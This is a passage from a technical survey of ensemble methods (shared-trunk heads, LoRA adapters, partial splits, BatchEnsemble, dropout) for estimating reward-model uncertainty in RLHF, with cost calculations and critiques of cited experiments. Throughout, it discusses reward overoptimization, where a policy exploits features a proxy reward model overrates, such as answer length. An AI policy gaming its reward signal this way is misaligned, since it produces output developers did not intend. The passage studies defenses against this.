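r_i = σ(g_i(z) + λ · f_i(z))

They set λ to 10, so if the fixed network outputs 0.3, it adds 3 to the total inside the sigmoid. That alone would move the score from 50% to 95%. To fit the training data, g_i has to learn to cancel this arbitrary contribution as well as predict the label. On unfamiliar inputs, nothing ensures that the cancellation still works. Each head has a different fixed network to cancel, so the remaining error differs between heads.

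For linear heads, this method is equivalent to anchoring. If the fixed part has weights φ and the trainable part has weights θ, the head's total weights are θ + λφ. Weight decay on θ then penalizes the distance between the total weights and λφ, which is an anchor at a random point. With MLP heads the two methods differ, because the prior is a fixed function added to the head's output, while the anchor restricts the weights.

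### One head in place of many

A developer can directly calculate the uncertainty in a response's score that a large number of linear heads would only estimate. The standard deviation of the heads' scores depends only on the features z and the covariance of the heads' weights. If the heads are random draws from the set of plausible weights, their covariance estimates how uncertain the weights are. With five heads, this estimate is crude because the covariance is zero in all but four of the 4,096 independent directions. When a response's features change in any of the remaining directions, all five scores change by the same amount.

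Five draws still give a fair but noisy estimate of the uncertainty for a response chosen without regard to the heads. The estimate is less reliable for a policy's responses, because optimization favors whatever raises the combined score and can drift in directions where the five heads happen to agree.

The Bayesian linear head replaces the sample with a formula. It begins with a normal distribution over the weights of a single head, centred on zero with variance 1/λ. After training, it approximates the distribution of plausible weights by another normal distribution, centred on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian H. This is known as a Laplace approximation. The score is still θ·z, and its uncertainty is

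u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose again that we have only two features, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The uncertainty u is 0.1 for a response with features (1, 0) and 1 for a response with features (0, 1). With 4,096 features, H⁻¹ has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 MB at 32 bits per entry. Calculating u takes about 34 million operations per response, far fewer than the trunk needs to process one token. This method has no ensemble members to take a minimum over, so the conservative score is θ·z minus a multiple of u.

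The formula also shows that anchored heads have less spread than the Bayesian head. Where the data's curvature is nine times that of the penalty, anchored heads keep 10% of their initial spread, while the Bayesian head keeps 32% of the prior's. The anchored heads all train on the same labels, so their spread doesn't reflect how much the weights would change with a different sample. Bootstrapping adds that variation and, under the approximation's assumptions, gives anchored heads the same spread as the Bayesian head.

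The weights w in the Hessian depend on the current θ, so the sum has to be recalculated whenever the head changes. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving them out, which lets a developer update H by adding δδᵀ for each new pair. Because w is at most 0.25, omitting it overstates the curvature from the data at least fourfold, and the multiple of u has to be adjusted to compensate. Because H contains only differences, the uncertainty also includes uncertainty about the features that responses to the same prompt share. To compare two candidate responses, it is better to replace z in the formula with the difference between their features.

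The Bayesian head shares the main weakness of linear heads. If a familiar feature doubles, the score and the uncertainty it contributes both double. So if the score minus a multiple of u rises with that feature at first, it keeps rising as the feature grows. In *RewardUQ*'s terms, the estimate may be well calibrated on ordinary test pairs and still fail to stop a policy that exploits such a feature.

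### Three heads against three reward models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether several heads could replace a full ensemble during PPO. They put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family and trained the trunk and heads together. They initialized the heads differently and expected this to produce enough diversity. The reward was the minimum of the three scores. The policy was also a 1.3B OPT model, and the gold model was a 6.7B OPT model. The prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions that Coste and colleagues had also used.

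The study compared the three heads with a single reward model and with a full ensemble of three. It ran PPO for 15 epochs, long enough to cause overoptimization, and averaged each method over three random seeds. With the single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads did better, and their gold score was similar to the full ensemble's.

Ahmed and colleagues trained the multi-head model for one epoch and each of the full ensemble's three members for three, so the multi-head model needed one training pass through the data instead of nine. Its weights also take up 2.6 GB during PPO instead of 7.8 GB. These figures follow from the design. Ahmed and colleagues claim "tremendous savings in memory and time" but report no measurements of either.

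The result is encouraging, though the comparison was easier than it looks. Coste and colleagues had found that four members did noticeably better than three, but Ahmed and colleagues read them as finding no gain from four or five, and so used three. The multi-head model therefore matched a full ensemble that was probably below its best. The difference in training length also makes it hard to isolate the effect of sharing the trunk. A reward model trained for one epoch has less opportunity to overfit than one trained for three, which could have helped the multi-head model regardless of how much its heads differed. And because the gold model belongs to the same family as the proxies, it may share some of their errors.

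Ahmed and colleagues also examined calibration, the match between predicted and actual preference probabilities. Gleave and Irving had earlier found that heads on a shared trunk improved calibration, but that their disagreement was only weakly related to error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their heads did better because the Alpaca instructions are more open-ended than the summarization tasks in that work, but they did not test this. The minimum was not well calibrated, as expected of a deliberately low estimate, but its high-confidence predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied.

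### Heads that report their own uncertainty

Yan and colleagues put their five heads on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and draws its score from the normal distribution they define. They first trained an ordinary single-head reward model, then trained the five heads with a squared-error loss, which keeps the heads' scores in the same range and so deals with the problem of different zero points.

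Two kinds of uncertainty are at work here. The standard deviation that one head outputs describes noise in the reward, which *RewardUQ* classes as aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more data would not remove. Differences between the heads' means are the better guide to epistemic uncertainty. Yan and colleagues use both. They take the mean of the head with the smallest standard deviation as the "nominal" reward, and combine it with the worst case over the heads:

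objective = λ · (nominal reward) + (1 − λ) · (minimum over the heads)

This is ordinary PPO on the nominal reward when λ is 1, and it uses only the minimum when λ is 0. The run used 24 GPUs, with ten each for the policy and the critic and two each for the reference model and the reward model. Even with five heads, the reward model used only as many GPUs as a single frozen model of the same size.

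Yan and colleagues evaluated the policies on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and GSM8K. After 200 steps of PPO, average accuracy was 1.0% higher with λ at 0.4 than with the nominal reward alone, and 1.4% higher with λ at 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains had grown to 2.4% and 2.0%. Using the mean of the heads did worse than using the minimum and tended to lead to a decline late in training. The gains are modest, and these tests are only indirectly related to what a preference reward model measures.

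One of their experiments also complicates the usual explanation of why the minimum helps. They replaced every head's score with random noise and ran PPO for 200 steps. Performance fell most when the reward was a single random score, less when it was the minimum of several, and least when it was constant. Random heads cannot detect bad answers, so the minimum must have helped for some other reason. Yan and colleagues point out that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. The minimum of five independent normal scores varies about a third less than a single score, which weakens the policy's training signal. Some of the stability of a conservative ensemble may therefore come from slower learning, which a developer could also get from a lower learning rate or a larger KL penalty.

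### How many heads are worth having

Additional heads require so few resources that a developer could easily use a hundred. Ahmed and colleagues present this as an advantage of their design, but they also suggest that about three heads may be best, because more could add noise instead of useful diversity. An October 2026 paper by Qiao and colleagues gives clearer experimental evidence in a different setting, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution by the probability that it will lead to a correct final answer.

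The trunk is InternVL3-8B, a model that handles both images and text. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned its language model together with 20 MLP heads, each with a random prior network. They then froze the trunk and heads and trained a small network to estimate which heads are most reliable for a given input. The final score is a weighted average of the heads' scores that gives much more weight to low scores. If two equally reliable heads give 0.8 and 0.9, the lower score gets 88% of the weight, so the final score is close to 0.8.

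To measure the effect of the number of heads, they had the model choose the best of 16 solutions on four visual reasoning benchmarks, and averaged the results over three training runs:

| Number of heads | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 56.05 |
| 20 | 56.50 |
| 50 | 56.44 |
| 100 | 56.57 |

Going from 10 heads to 20 adds 0.45 points, and going from 20 to 100 adds 0.07. On individual benchmarks, the standard deviation between training runs was typically around 0.6 points, so even the 0.45-point gain is uncertain. Extra heads show no sign of doing harm, at least with random priors and learned weights. The smallest ensemble had 10 heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether three or five would have done as well.

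The weight of the random priors, which keep the heads different from one another, had a larger effect than the number of heads. With 20 heads, reducing this weight from 10 to 0.1 lowered average accuracy from 56.50% to 55.19%. Raising it to 50 also lowered accuracy somewhat, presumably because the trainable heads could no longer cancel the noise properly. The rule for combining the scores mattered almost as much. A plain average of the heads reached 55.35%, only slightly above the 54.96% of a single-head model, although the single-head model had trained on all the data and the heads on only 80% of it.

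The design added 38 million parameters to a model of 7.94 billion, or 0.48%, with about half of them in the fixed prior networks. A hundred such heads would add about 2.3%. Choosing among 16 solutions puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, and Qiao and colleagues did not train a policy against theirs. A policy trained against the heads for thousands of steps has far more opportunity to find answers that all of them score too highly.

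## Ensembles of LoRA adapters on one base model

Heads on a shared trunk all use the same features, so they can disagree only about how much each feature should count. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets the members of an ensemble compute different features while the GPU stores the large network only once. Each member has a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and usually its own head. The drawback is that every member has to process the response separately, which takes more computation.

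### How an adapter changes a network

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the method at Microsoft to adapt one large model to many tasks. A transformer layer multiplies its input x by several large weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + BAx

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, which is often 8. In that case A reduces the 4,096 numbers in the input to eight, and B turns those eight into a change to the layer's output. (Implementations also multiply BAx by a constant, which works much like a learning rate.)

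Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so every member starts as an exact copy of the base model, apart from its head. The first step of plain gradient descent already separates the members. Suppose that full fine-tuning would change W by a matrix G. While B is zero, A has no gradient, and the step on B produces

BA = G · AᵀA

Multiplying by AᵀA keeps only the part of G that acts on the eight input directions in the rows of A. Two members with different random A matrices therefore learn from much the same correction, but each along its own eight directions. A also changes in later steps.

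### What the adapters save

An adapter of rank r on one matrix has r × (inputs + outputs) parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Adapters are commonly applied to two matrices in each layer. In a 7B model with 32 layers, this gives 64 adapted matrices and 4.2 million parameters per ensemble member, or 0.06% of the model.

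Five members take up about 42 MB at 16 bits per weight. In the GRPO example with adapters on the policy, the total would stay at roughly 28 GB, compared with 84 GB for five full reward models. If the reward model and the policy started from the same base, one 14 GB copy could serve for everything, much as in Hydra.

Training also needs far less memory. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, an adapter needs 67 MB on top of the 14 GB for the frozen base, while full fine-tuning needs 112 GB. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes optimizer memory savings as one of the main motivations for LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues reduced training memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

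LoRA reduces training time much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, which may be only 0.06% of the total. For a model with N parameters, an update takes about 4N operations per token, compared with 6N for full fine-tuning, because gradients must pass back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below. Training five LoRA members therefore takes about 20N operations per token, compared with 30N for five full models. In the GPT-3 experiments, LoRA raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, which is about a quarter less time per token.

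### Why every member needs its own pass

In the first adapted layer, all members receive the same input, so the network could compute Wx once and add a different BAx for each member. The outputs then differ, so every later layer has to multiply its frozen weights by k different inputs. Five members therefore take five nearly complete forward passes, or 10N operations per token, the same as five full reward models.

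Averaging the adapters would reduce this to one pass, but it would produce a single score and remove the disagreement that makes the ensemble useful. Developers can save some computation by adapting only the upper layers, since the members then share the computation in the lower layers.

There are two ways to run the members from one copy of the base. The simpler one is to merge an adapter into the base by computing W + BA in advance. The merged network runs exactly as fast as an ordinary model. To switch members, the system subtracts one BA and adds another, which takes about 34 billion operations for the 7B example, roughly what the model needs to process two or three tokens. Hu, Shen and colleagues point out that merging makes it hard to mix requests for different adapters in one batch. This is a problem for a company serving many customers with separate adapters, but it hardly matters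 for an ensemble, because every member has to score every response and the system can run the whole batch through one member before switching to the next.

The alternative is to leave the adapters unmerged, put k copies of each response in the batch and apply a different adapter to each copy. The GPU then reads each frozen matrix from memory once for all the copies. This reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic, and the larger batch needs more working memory.

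Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, measured the effect with 16 members on an 87-million-parameter image classifier. They ran the LoRA members together and the full networks one after another on the same GPU:

| | 16 full networks | 16 LoRA members |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,392 million | 97 million |
| Memory for inference | 22.1 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Time to classify one image | 83 ms | 15 ms |
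| Time for one training epoch | 1,824 s | 1,832 s |

The LoRA ensemble classified a single image over five times faster because one image leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. This advantage disappeared in training, which used batches of 32 images. Scoring responses during reinforcement learning is more like training on these batches, because even one reward model keeps the GPU busy. Five LoRA members will therefore probably take close to five times as long as one.

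Training all the members together used 15.8 GB of memory, while training one full network at a time used 2.0 GB. The adapters are tiny, but joint training has to store the intermediate results of all 16 passes. When memory is short, training the adapters one after another is better.

### Pushing the adapters apart

Members that start from the same network and change it only slightly may give very similar scores. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that ordinary LoRA ensembles measured uncertainty poorly for this reason. When they trained a policy against one, the members' disagreement rose rapidly until the policy was about 50 nats from its starting point. This made it hard to tell good responses from those of overoptimized policies, which were about 50 to 100 nats away. Their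 method, UP-RLHF, adds a term to reward model training that is meant to keep the adapters different.

For each adapted matrix, Zhai and colleagues stack the A matrices of all the members. Five members at rank 8 give a stack of 40 rows. Only eight of these rows are independent if the members are identical, but all 40 could be if the members are very different. The number of independent rows, called the rank of the stack, changes only in whole numbers, so gradient descent can't increase it gradually. Zhai and colleagues instead use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stack's singular values. These values measure how strongly a matrix acts along a set of perpendicular directions. They divide the nuclear norm by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so that scaling up the weights doesn't increase the result.

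Two rows of length 1 show how the ratio works. If they are identical, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, both norms are 1.41, and the ratio is 1. If they are at right angles, the singular values are both 1, the nuclear norm is 2, the Frobenius norm is 1.41, and the ratio is 1.41. At an angle of 60 degrees the ratio is already 1.37, so the term does little to push apart rows that already differ moderately.

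The training objective is

Σ log σ( r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻) ) + λ · (average of ‖A‖* / ‖A‖F over the adapted matrices)

where r̄ is the mean of the members' scores, ‖A‖* and ‖A‖F are the nuclear and Frobenius norms of a stack, and λ sets the strength of the diversity term. Zhai and colleagues call this expression a loss, but it makes sense only if training maximizes it. Minimizing it would teach the model to prefer the rejected responses and make the adapters more alike.

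The objective fits the members' mean score, not each member's own score. If two members give a training pair score gaps of 5 and −3, the mean gap is 1, the same as if both had given 1, so the first term does not discourage the disagreement. This happens even though the pair is in the training data and one member ranks it wrongly. Some of the ensemble's spread may therefore be arbitrary and have little to do with missing data. Training each member on its own loss would avoid this.

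### Penalizing disagreement during reinforcement learning

UP-RLHF uses disagreement among the ensemble members to address a weakness of the ordinary KL penalty. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, but the reward model is reliable only near the preference data. For a single response, the penalty can even become a bonus. If a bad response is half as probable as it was at the start, its log ratio is about −0.7, so subtracting the penalty raises the reward slightly. If the reward model also scores the response too highly, both terms encourage the policy to produce it.

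Zhai and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as a rough measure of distance from the preference data, and give the policy the reward

r̄ − β₂ · (u − ū)

Here u is the standard deviation of the members' scores for the response, ū is the average of u over all responses so far, and β₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting ū shifts all rewards by the same amount, so responses rank as they would under the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

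They handle the KL penalty separately by directly minimizing the square of the log ratio. The square is never negative, so a response that has become less probable no longer gets a bonus.

The ū term doesn't solve the problem of different zero points. Suppose the members' offsets alone give every response a standard deviation of 2.5. An unrelated disagreement with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the total only to 2.55. Subtracting the average removes the constant 2.5 but leaves a signal of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The UP-RLHF objective has no centring term to prevent this.

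### What UP-RLHF achieved

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with five members in each ensemble. The first task was summarizing Reddit posts, with a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy and a 350-million-parameter OPT reward model. The gold model, a fine-tuned GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, also relabeled the training data. The second task was answering questions helpfully, with Llama-2-7B as the base of both the policy and the reward model. The reward model was trained on human labels, and the gold model was SteamSHP-XL, which has only 3 billion parameters but was trained on more preference data.

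They first measured how often the reward models chose the preferred response in held-out pairs:

| Reward model | OPT-350M, accuracy | Llama-2-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, full fine-tuning | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| LoRA ensemble with diversity term | 69.7% | 72.0% |

The diversity term added one point for Llama and nothing for OPT. The comparison included neither a single LoRA model nor an ensemble of fully fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether the other gains came from LoRA or from combining five members.

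The study's calibration results are hard to interpret. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the values here range from 0.48 to 0.52. A model that gave every pair a 50% chance and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.2. *RewardUQ* typically found errors below 0.1 for all the methods it compared, including LoRA ensembles. Zhai and colleagues may have distorted the values by rescaling the score gaps before measuring calibration, so that the largest gap in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence. The diversity term lowered the error from 0.496 to 0.485 for Llama and raised it from 0.480 to 0.481 for OPT, but neither change is good evidence of how the term affects calibration.

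The results for the policies are clearer. On the summarization task, averaged over four random seeds, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still overoptimized badly. Adding the disagreement penalty kept the members' disagreement within a moderate range and eliminated overoptimization. The reward model's score ended lower and the gold score higher, as they should when a defense works. Coste and colleagues had similarly found that, with full ensembles, penalizing disagreement protected the policy better than averaging did.

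UP-RLHF also earned clearly higher gold scores than ordinary RLHF on both tasks, and on summarization its policy moved less from the initial policy. But ordinary RLHF used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the two methods differ in the use of LoRA, the number of members, the diversity term, the disagreement penalty and the form of the KL penalty. Only the disagreement penalty has an ablation that isolates its effect on the policy.

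The missing experiment is to train a policy with the disagreement penalty on an ordinary LoRA ensemble, without the diversity term. If that policy did as well as UP-RLHF, developers could leave out the term, which requires a singular value decomposition of every stack during training. Zhai and colleagues report that with the diversity term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point, rather than rapidly at the beginning. A gradual rise is a better warning signal, but it doesn't establish that the diversity term would lead to a better policy.

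### Different adapters can give the same scores

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the diversity term has much effect. Random A matrices are almost perpendicular before training begins. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 0 means a right angle. For a stack of 40 random rows, the ratio of the norms starts within about 0.1% of its maximum, √40 or 6.3. The term can therefore barely increase diversity at the start, and can only stop the A matrices from becoming more alike during training.

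*RewardUQ* keeps its adapters apart with the same anchor it uses for MLP heads, which is simpler because it doesn't require singular values. The anchor pulls each adapter towards its own random starting point. For A, these starting points are already nearly perpendicular to each other.

More importantly, perpendicular adapters can produce identical scores. Suppose a layer has one feature for the number of words in a response and another for the number of sentences, and the two always rise together in the training data. If one member's A uses only the word feature and another's uses only the sentence feature, the ratio is at its maximum. But if longer answers tend to win, both members learn to reward length and give ordinary text the same scores. A policy that writes ever longer answers with sentences of normal length will raise both scores equally. The members will disagree only if the policy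 breaks the pattern, for example by writing one very long sentence. Diversity in A can therefore help against unusual responses but fail to help when a policy takes a familiar feature too far. The term also ignores B, and if a member's B is close to zero, its A has almost no effect on the score.

An experiment by Mühlematter and colleagues supports this. They trained eight-member LoRA ensembles to classify images of skin lesions, varied the size of the random initial weights, and measured diversity as 1 minus the average correlation between the members' weight matrices. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.1% as diversity rose from 0.006 to 0.184. When diversity rose further to 0.511, accuracy reached only 88.2% and the loss on test images hardly changed. The early improvement may not come from diversity alone, because larger initial weights also change how fast each member learns.

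### LoRA ensembles outside reward modelling

Mühlematter and colleagues compared LoRA and full ensembles on images, sound and text. On several tasks the LoRA ensemble was more accurate, but a single LoRA model was often more accurate than a single fully fine-tuned one as well. The useful comparison for an ensemble is how much accuracy each type gained by combining members:

| Task | Members | Full fine-tuning, one → ensemble | LoRA, one → ensemble |
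|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 16 | 76.6 → 79.8% (+3.2) | 79.6 → 82.5% (+2.9) |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 16 | 84.1 → 85.8% (+1.7) | 83.2 → 88.0% (+4.8) |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist) | 4 | 42.6 → 49.6% (+7.0) | 47.7 → 49.3% (+1.6) |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 8 | 89.6 → 91.3% (+1.7) | 88.0 → 91.1% (+3.1) |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 8 | 92.5 → 93.2% (+0.7) | 91.6 → 92.7% (+1.1) |

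Ensembling improved LoRA about as much as it improved full fine-tuning, or more, on four of the five tasks. The exception was the species dataset, by far the largest. Extra parameters don't explain the gains. On CIFAR-100, a single rank-128 adapter with nearly as many trained parameters as the whole ensemble reached only 77.0%.

On the skin lesion images, LoRA members also disagreed about an image's label more often than members of the full ensemble did. Zhai and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that LoRA members are more alike than fully fine-tuned ones. The two studies may differ because of the size of the initial weights, which Mühlematter and colleagues found to matter a lot. LoRA members were also slightly less accurate individually on this task, and less accurate models tend to disagree more.

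Freezing the base was important. When Mühlematter and colleagues trained the base network along with four adapters on the species dataset, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 44.0% and calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.249. They suspect that the shared weights learned most of what the adapters otherwise would have, which left the members nearly identical. The same can happen when developers train a trunk together with several heads. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their reward models by training the shared base first and the adapters afterwards.

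For the sentiment task, the study also tested the method from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, which trains one adapter and estimates its uncertainty with a Laplace approximation, as the Bayesian linear head does for a single layer. Its calibration error was slightly lower than the LoRA ensemble's (0.036 vs. 0.038), but it was less accurate (90.7% vs. 92.7%) and more than ten times slower. Using one adapter instead of several therefore does not necessarily save time.

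These results are encouraging for LoRA ensembles in general, but none of the tests involved a policy searching for inputs that the members overrate. An ensemble can classify ordinary images well even if all its members share some errors.

### Adapters or heads

*RewardUQ* gives some guidance on when adapters are worth their extra computation. Its LoRA ensembles had eight adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head. On general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did better than MLP heads or a Bayesian head on a frozen trunk, as measured by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. This makes sense, because adapters can create features for judging responses when the base model lacks them. On models already fine-tuned as reward models, the frozen-trunk methods improved greatly, and no method was best across all settings.

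A developer who already has a good reward model can therefore try heads first, since they need only one pass per response. Adapters make more sense when starting from a general language model. Adapters' computing requirements limited *RewardUQ* to LoRA ensembles of up to 4 billion parameters, though it tested frozen trunks of up to 32 billion. It did not train policies, so it does not show which type resists overoptimization better.

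### When disagreement is worth seeking out

*PRISM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) uses a LoRA ensemble in chip design. A language model rewrites the code that describes a circuit, and a simulator discards versions that behave differently from the original. A synthesis tool can measure the area, power and delay of the remaining versions, but it is too slow to run on all of them. Five reward models, all LoRA adaptations of Qwen2.5-7B with different random seeds, predict which versions are worth measuring.

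PRISM ranks a version by the mean of its five scores plus half their variance, so it rewards disagreement, whereas a conservative rule penalizes it. For example, three scores of 1, 1 and 4 would give 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, higher than the 1.5 given by three scores of 1.5. The approaches differ because mistakes have different consequences. In PRISM, the synthesis tool checks every version that the reward models select, so an overrated one wastes a single measurement, and an uncertain one might turn out to be unusually good. In RLHF, the policy learns directly from the score, and no one corrects an error before it changes the weights.

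Scoring, which requires passes through five 7B models, takes only 12% of PRISM's running time. Synthesis takes 50%, even with most of the candidates filtered out. Choosing versions at random instead of with the reward models lowered the best result from 0.98 to 0.72 on the study's normalized scale. But Abdollahi and colleagues did not test one reward model alone or a ranking without the disagreement term, so the experiment supports using a reward model but doesn't show that five adapters are better than one.

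## Sharing the lower layers and splitting the upper ones

Putting adapters in every layer saves memory but not much computation, because the members' calculations diverge from the first adapted layer onward. If the members differ only in the upper layers, they can all share one pass through the lower layers. This partially shared ensemble lies between k heads on one trunk and k full models.

### What a split costs

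The layers of a transformer are usually all the same size, so the cost is easy to estimate. If the members share a fraction s of the layers and each has its own copy of the rest, the ensemble's parameters and the computation for a forward pass are both about

s + k(1 − s)

times those of one model. Suppose five members share the first 28 layers of a 32-layer model and have their own top four. Then s is 0.875, and the total is 0.875 + 5 × 0.125 = 1.5 times one model, compared with 5 times for a full ensemble. Each further layer that the members stop sharing adds 0.125.

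| Layers each member has to itself | Cost relative to one model | Weights at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (heads only) | 1.0 | 14 GB |
| 1 | 1.1 | 16 GB |
| 4 | 1.5 | 21 GB |
| 8 | 2.0 | 28 GB |
| 16 | 3.0 | 42 GB |
| 32 (full ensemble) | 5.0 | 70 GB |

Training can take even less compute if the developer freezes the 28 shared layers, which then need only a forward pass, at 1.75N operations per token. Training five copies of the top four layers takes another 3.75N, for a total of 5.5N, slightly less than the 6N for fully fine-tuning a single model.

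The members can also use LoRA adapters in the top four layers instead of full copies. This reduces memory use to about that of a single model, but computation stays at 1.5 times a single model's.

### Where to split

The design comes from image recognition. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) called such ensembles TreeNets because the members branch from a common trunk. They reasoned that the lower layers of an image classifier learn simple, generic features that vary little between networks, so separate copies of those layers are mostly wasted.

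They trained five-member TreeNets on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and moved the branching point up through the network. One of their architectures resembled AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones:

| Layers the members share | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (full ensemble) | 59.5 |
| First convolutional layer | 59.6 |
| First two | 59.3 |
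| First three | 58.4 |
| First four | 57.7 |
| All five | 55.3 |
| Single model, for comparison | 56.8 |

Sharing one or two layers caused no measurable loss in performance. Sharing all five made the ensemble worse than a single model, even though each member still had its own fully connected layers, which hold most of this network's parameters. The number of separate parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much an ensemble improves on a single model.

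With a second architecture, Network in Network, four-member TreeNets reached 65.5% to 65.7% accuracy wherever they branched, compared with 64.1% for a full ensemble and 58.9% for a single model. Each branch was 2 to 3 points more accurate than a separately trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the shared layers learned better features because they received gradients from every branch, so some of the improvement came from better members rather than more varied ones. They recommend sharing only the first one or two layers, which saves few parameters. Their best Network in Network TreeNet had only 7% fewer than the full ensemble.

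They also found that each branch needs its own loss. When they trained the AlexNet-type ensemble on the average of its members' scores, accuracy fell from 59.9% to 56.6%, about the same as a single model. UP-RLHF trains its LoRA members on their mean score, and this result is another reason to doubt that choice.

The networks in the AlexNet experiment started from random weights, whereas the members of a reward model ensemble usually start from the same pretrained model. Even in a full ensemble, their lower layers start out alike, so sharing those layers may lose less diversity than it did with AlexNet, though this is a guess. Literature searches found no study that varies the depth of the split in a reward model and measures overoptimization. Ahmed and colleagues compared only the two extremes, linear heads and a full ensemble, and the survey of earlier methods in *RewardUQ* lists no design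 that splits the network partway up.

The experiment would be simple to set up. Researchers could use the proxy and gold design of Coste and colleagues, keep the data and the number of members fixed, and train a policy against ensembles that split at different depths. Until someone does this, developers can use the formula to estimate the resources each split requires, but not how much protection it provides.

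### Rescaling the shared weights

Members can also share every large matrix and differ by a small modification to each one. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave each member two vectors per layer, one that rescales the layer's inputs and one that rescales its outputs:

Wᵢx = rᵢ ∘ W(sᵢ ∘ x)

Here ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, W is the shared matrix, and sᵢ and rᵢ belong to member i. This is the same as multiplying W, entry by entry, by the rank-one matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each member adds 8,192 numbers, an eighth of what a rank-8 LoRA adapter adds. An ensemble of four members made a small image classifier 10% larger, whereas three more full copies would have added 300%.

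The saving in computation is less certain. The system repeats each input once per member and processes all the copies in one batch. Wen and colleagues measured a threefold speedup over four separate networks. But *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of members. The speedup will therefore probably shrink on large batches of responses, as it does with LoRA members.

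The evidence is mixed on whether BatchEnsemble improves accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, Wen and colleagues measured 78.3% accuracy for a single network, 80.3% for BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for a full ensemble. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found no gain on the easier CIFAR-10, where a single network reached 94.1%, BatchEnsemble 93.8% and a full ensemble 95.2%. They also measured how much the members' predictions differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. On photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, the difference was 0.277 for the full ensemble and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and predictions.

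Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to the larger networks and longer training in the original study, and they did not test transformers. According to a review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the members lack diversity because the gradient of the shared weights overwhelms the small differences between them. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that making the members' vectors perpendicular at the start worked no better than the original method of setting each entry to 1 or −1 at random.

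Giving BatchEnsemble's multipliers random signs creates a further problem for reward models, because it would flip the sign of about half the weights in every matrix and ruin the pretrained network. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024), which adapts BatchEnsemble to pretrained language models, therefore starts the multipliers close to 1. This preserves what the network has learned but makes the members almost identical at the start. Freezing the shared weights might help them diverge, as it did in the LoRA ensembles of Mühlematter and colleagues.

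### Dropout sampling

Dropout reduces overfitting by setting a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each training step. Developers normally switch it off after training. In dropout sampling, also called Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and score the same response several times. Each random selection acts as an ensemble member, and the spread of the scores is the uncertainty estimate.

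Sampling with dropout adds no parameters, but each sample needs its own pass through the layers where dropout acts. Five samples take five times the computation of one score when dropout acts in every layer. This falls to 1.5 times if dropout acts only in the top four of 32 layers and the samples share one pass through the lower 28.

The benefit varies between tasks. In a translation experiment, Wen and colleagues found that averaging 16 dropout samples predicted the text no better than a single pass. In the house-number test, dropout's disagreement score was 0.122, well above BatchEnsemble's but less than half the full ensemble's. RewardUQ cites two studies that used dropout in reward models.

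A more basic objection is that dropout noise doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulates, as epistemic uncertainty should, because the developer fixes the dropout rate. Penalizing rewards for dropout noise may therefore lower the scores of responses for which the model has plenty of data.

### POETS: sixteen members on one trunk

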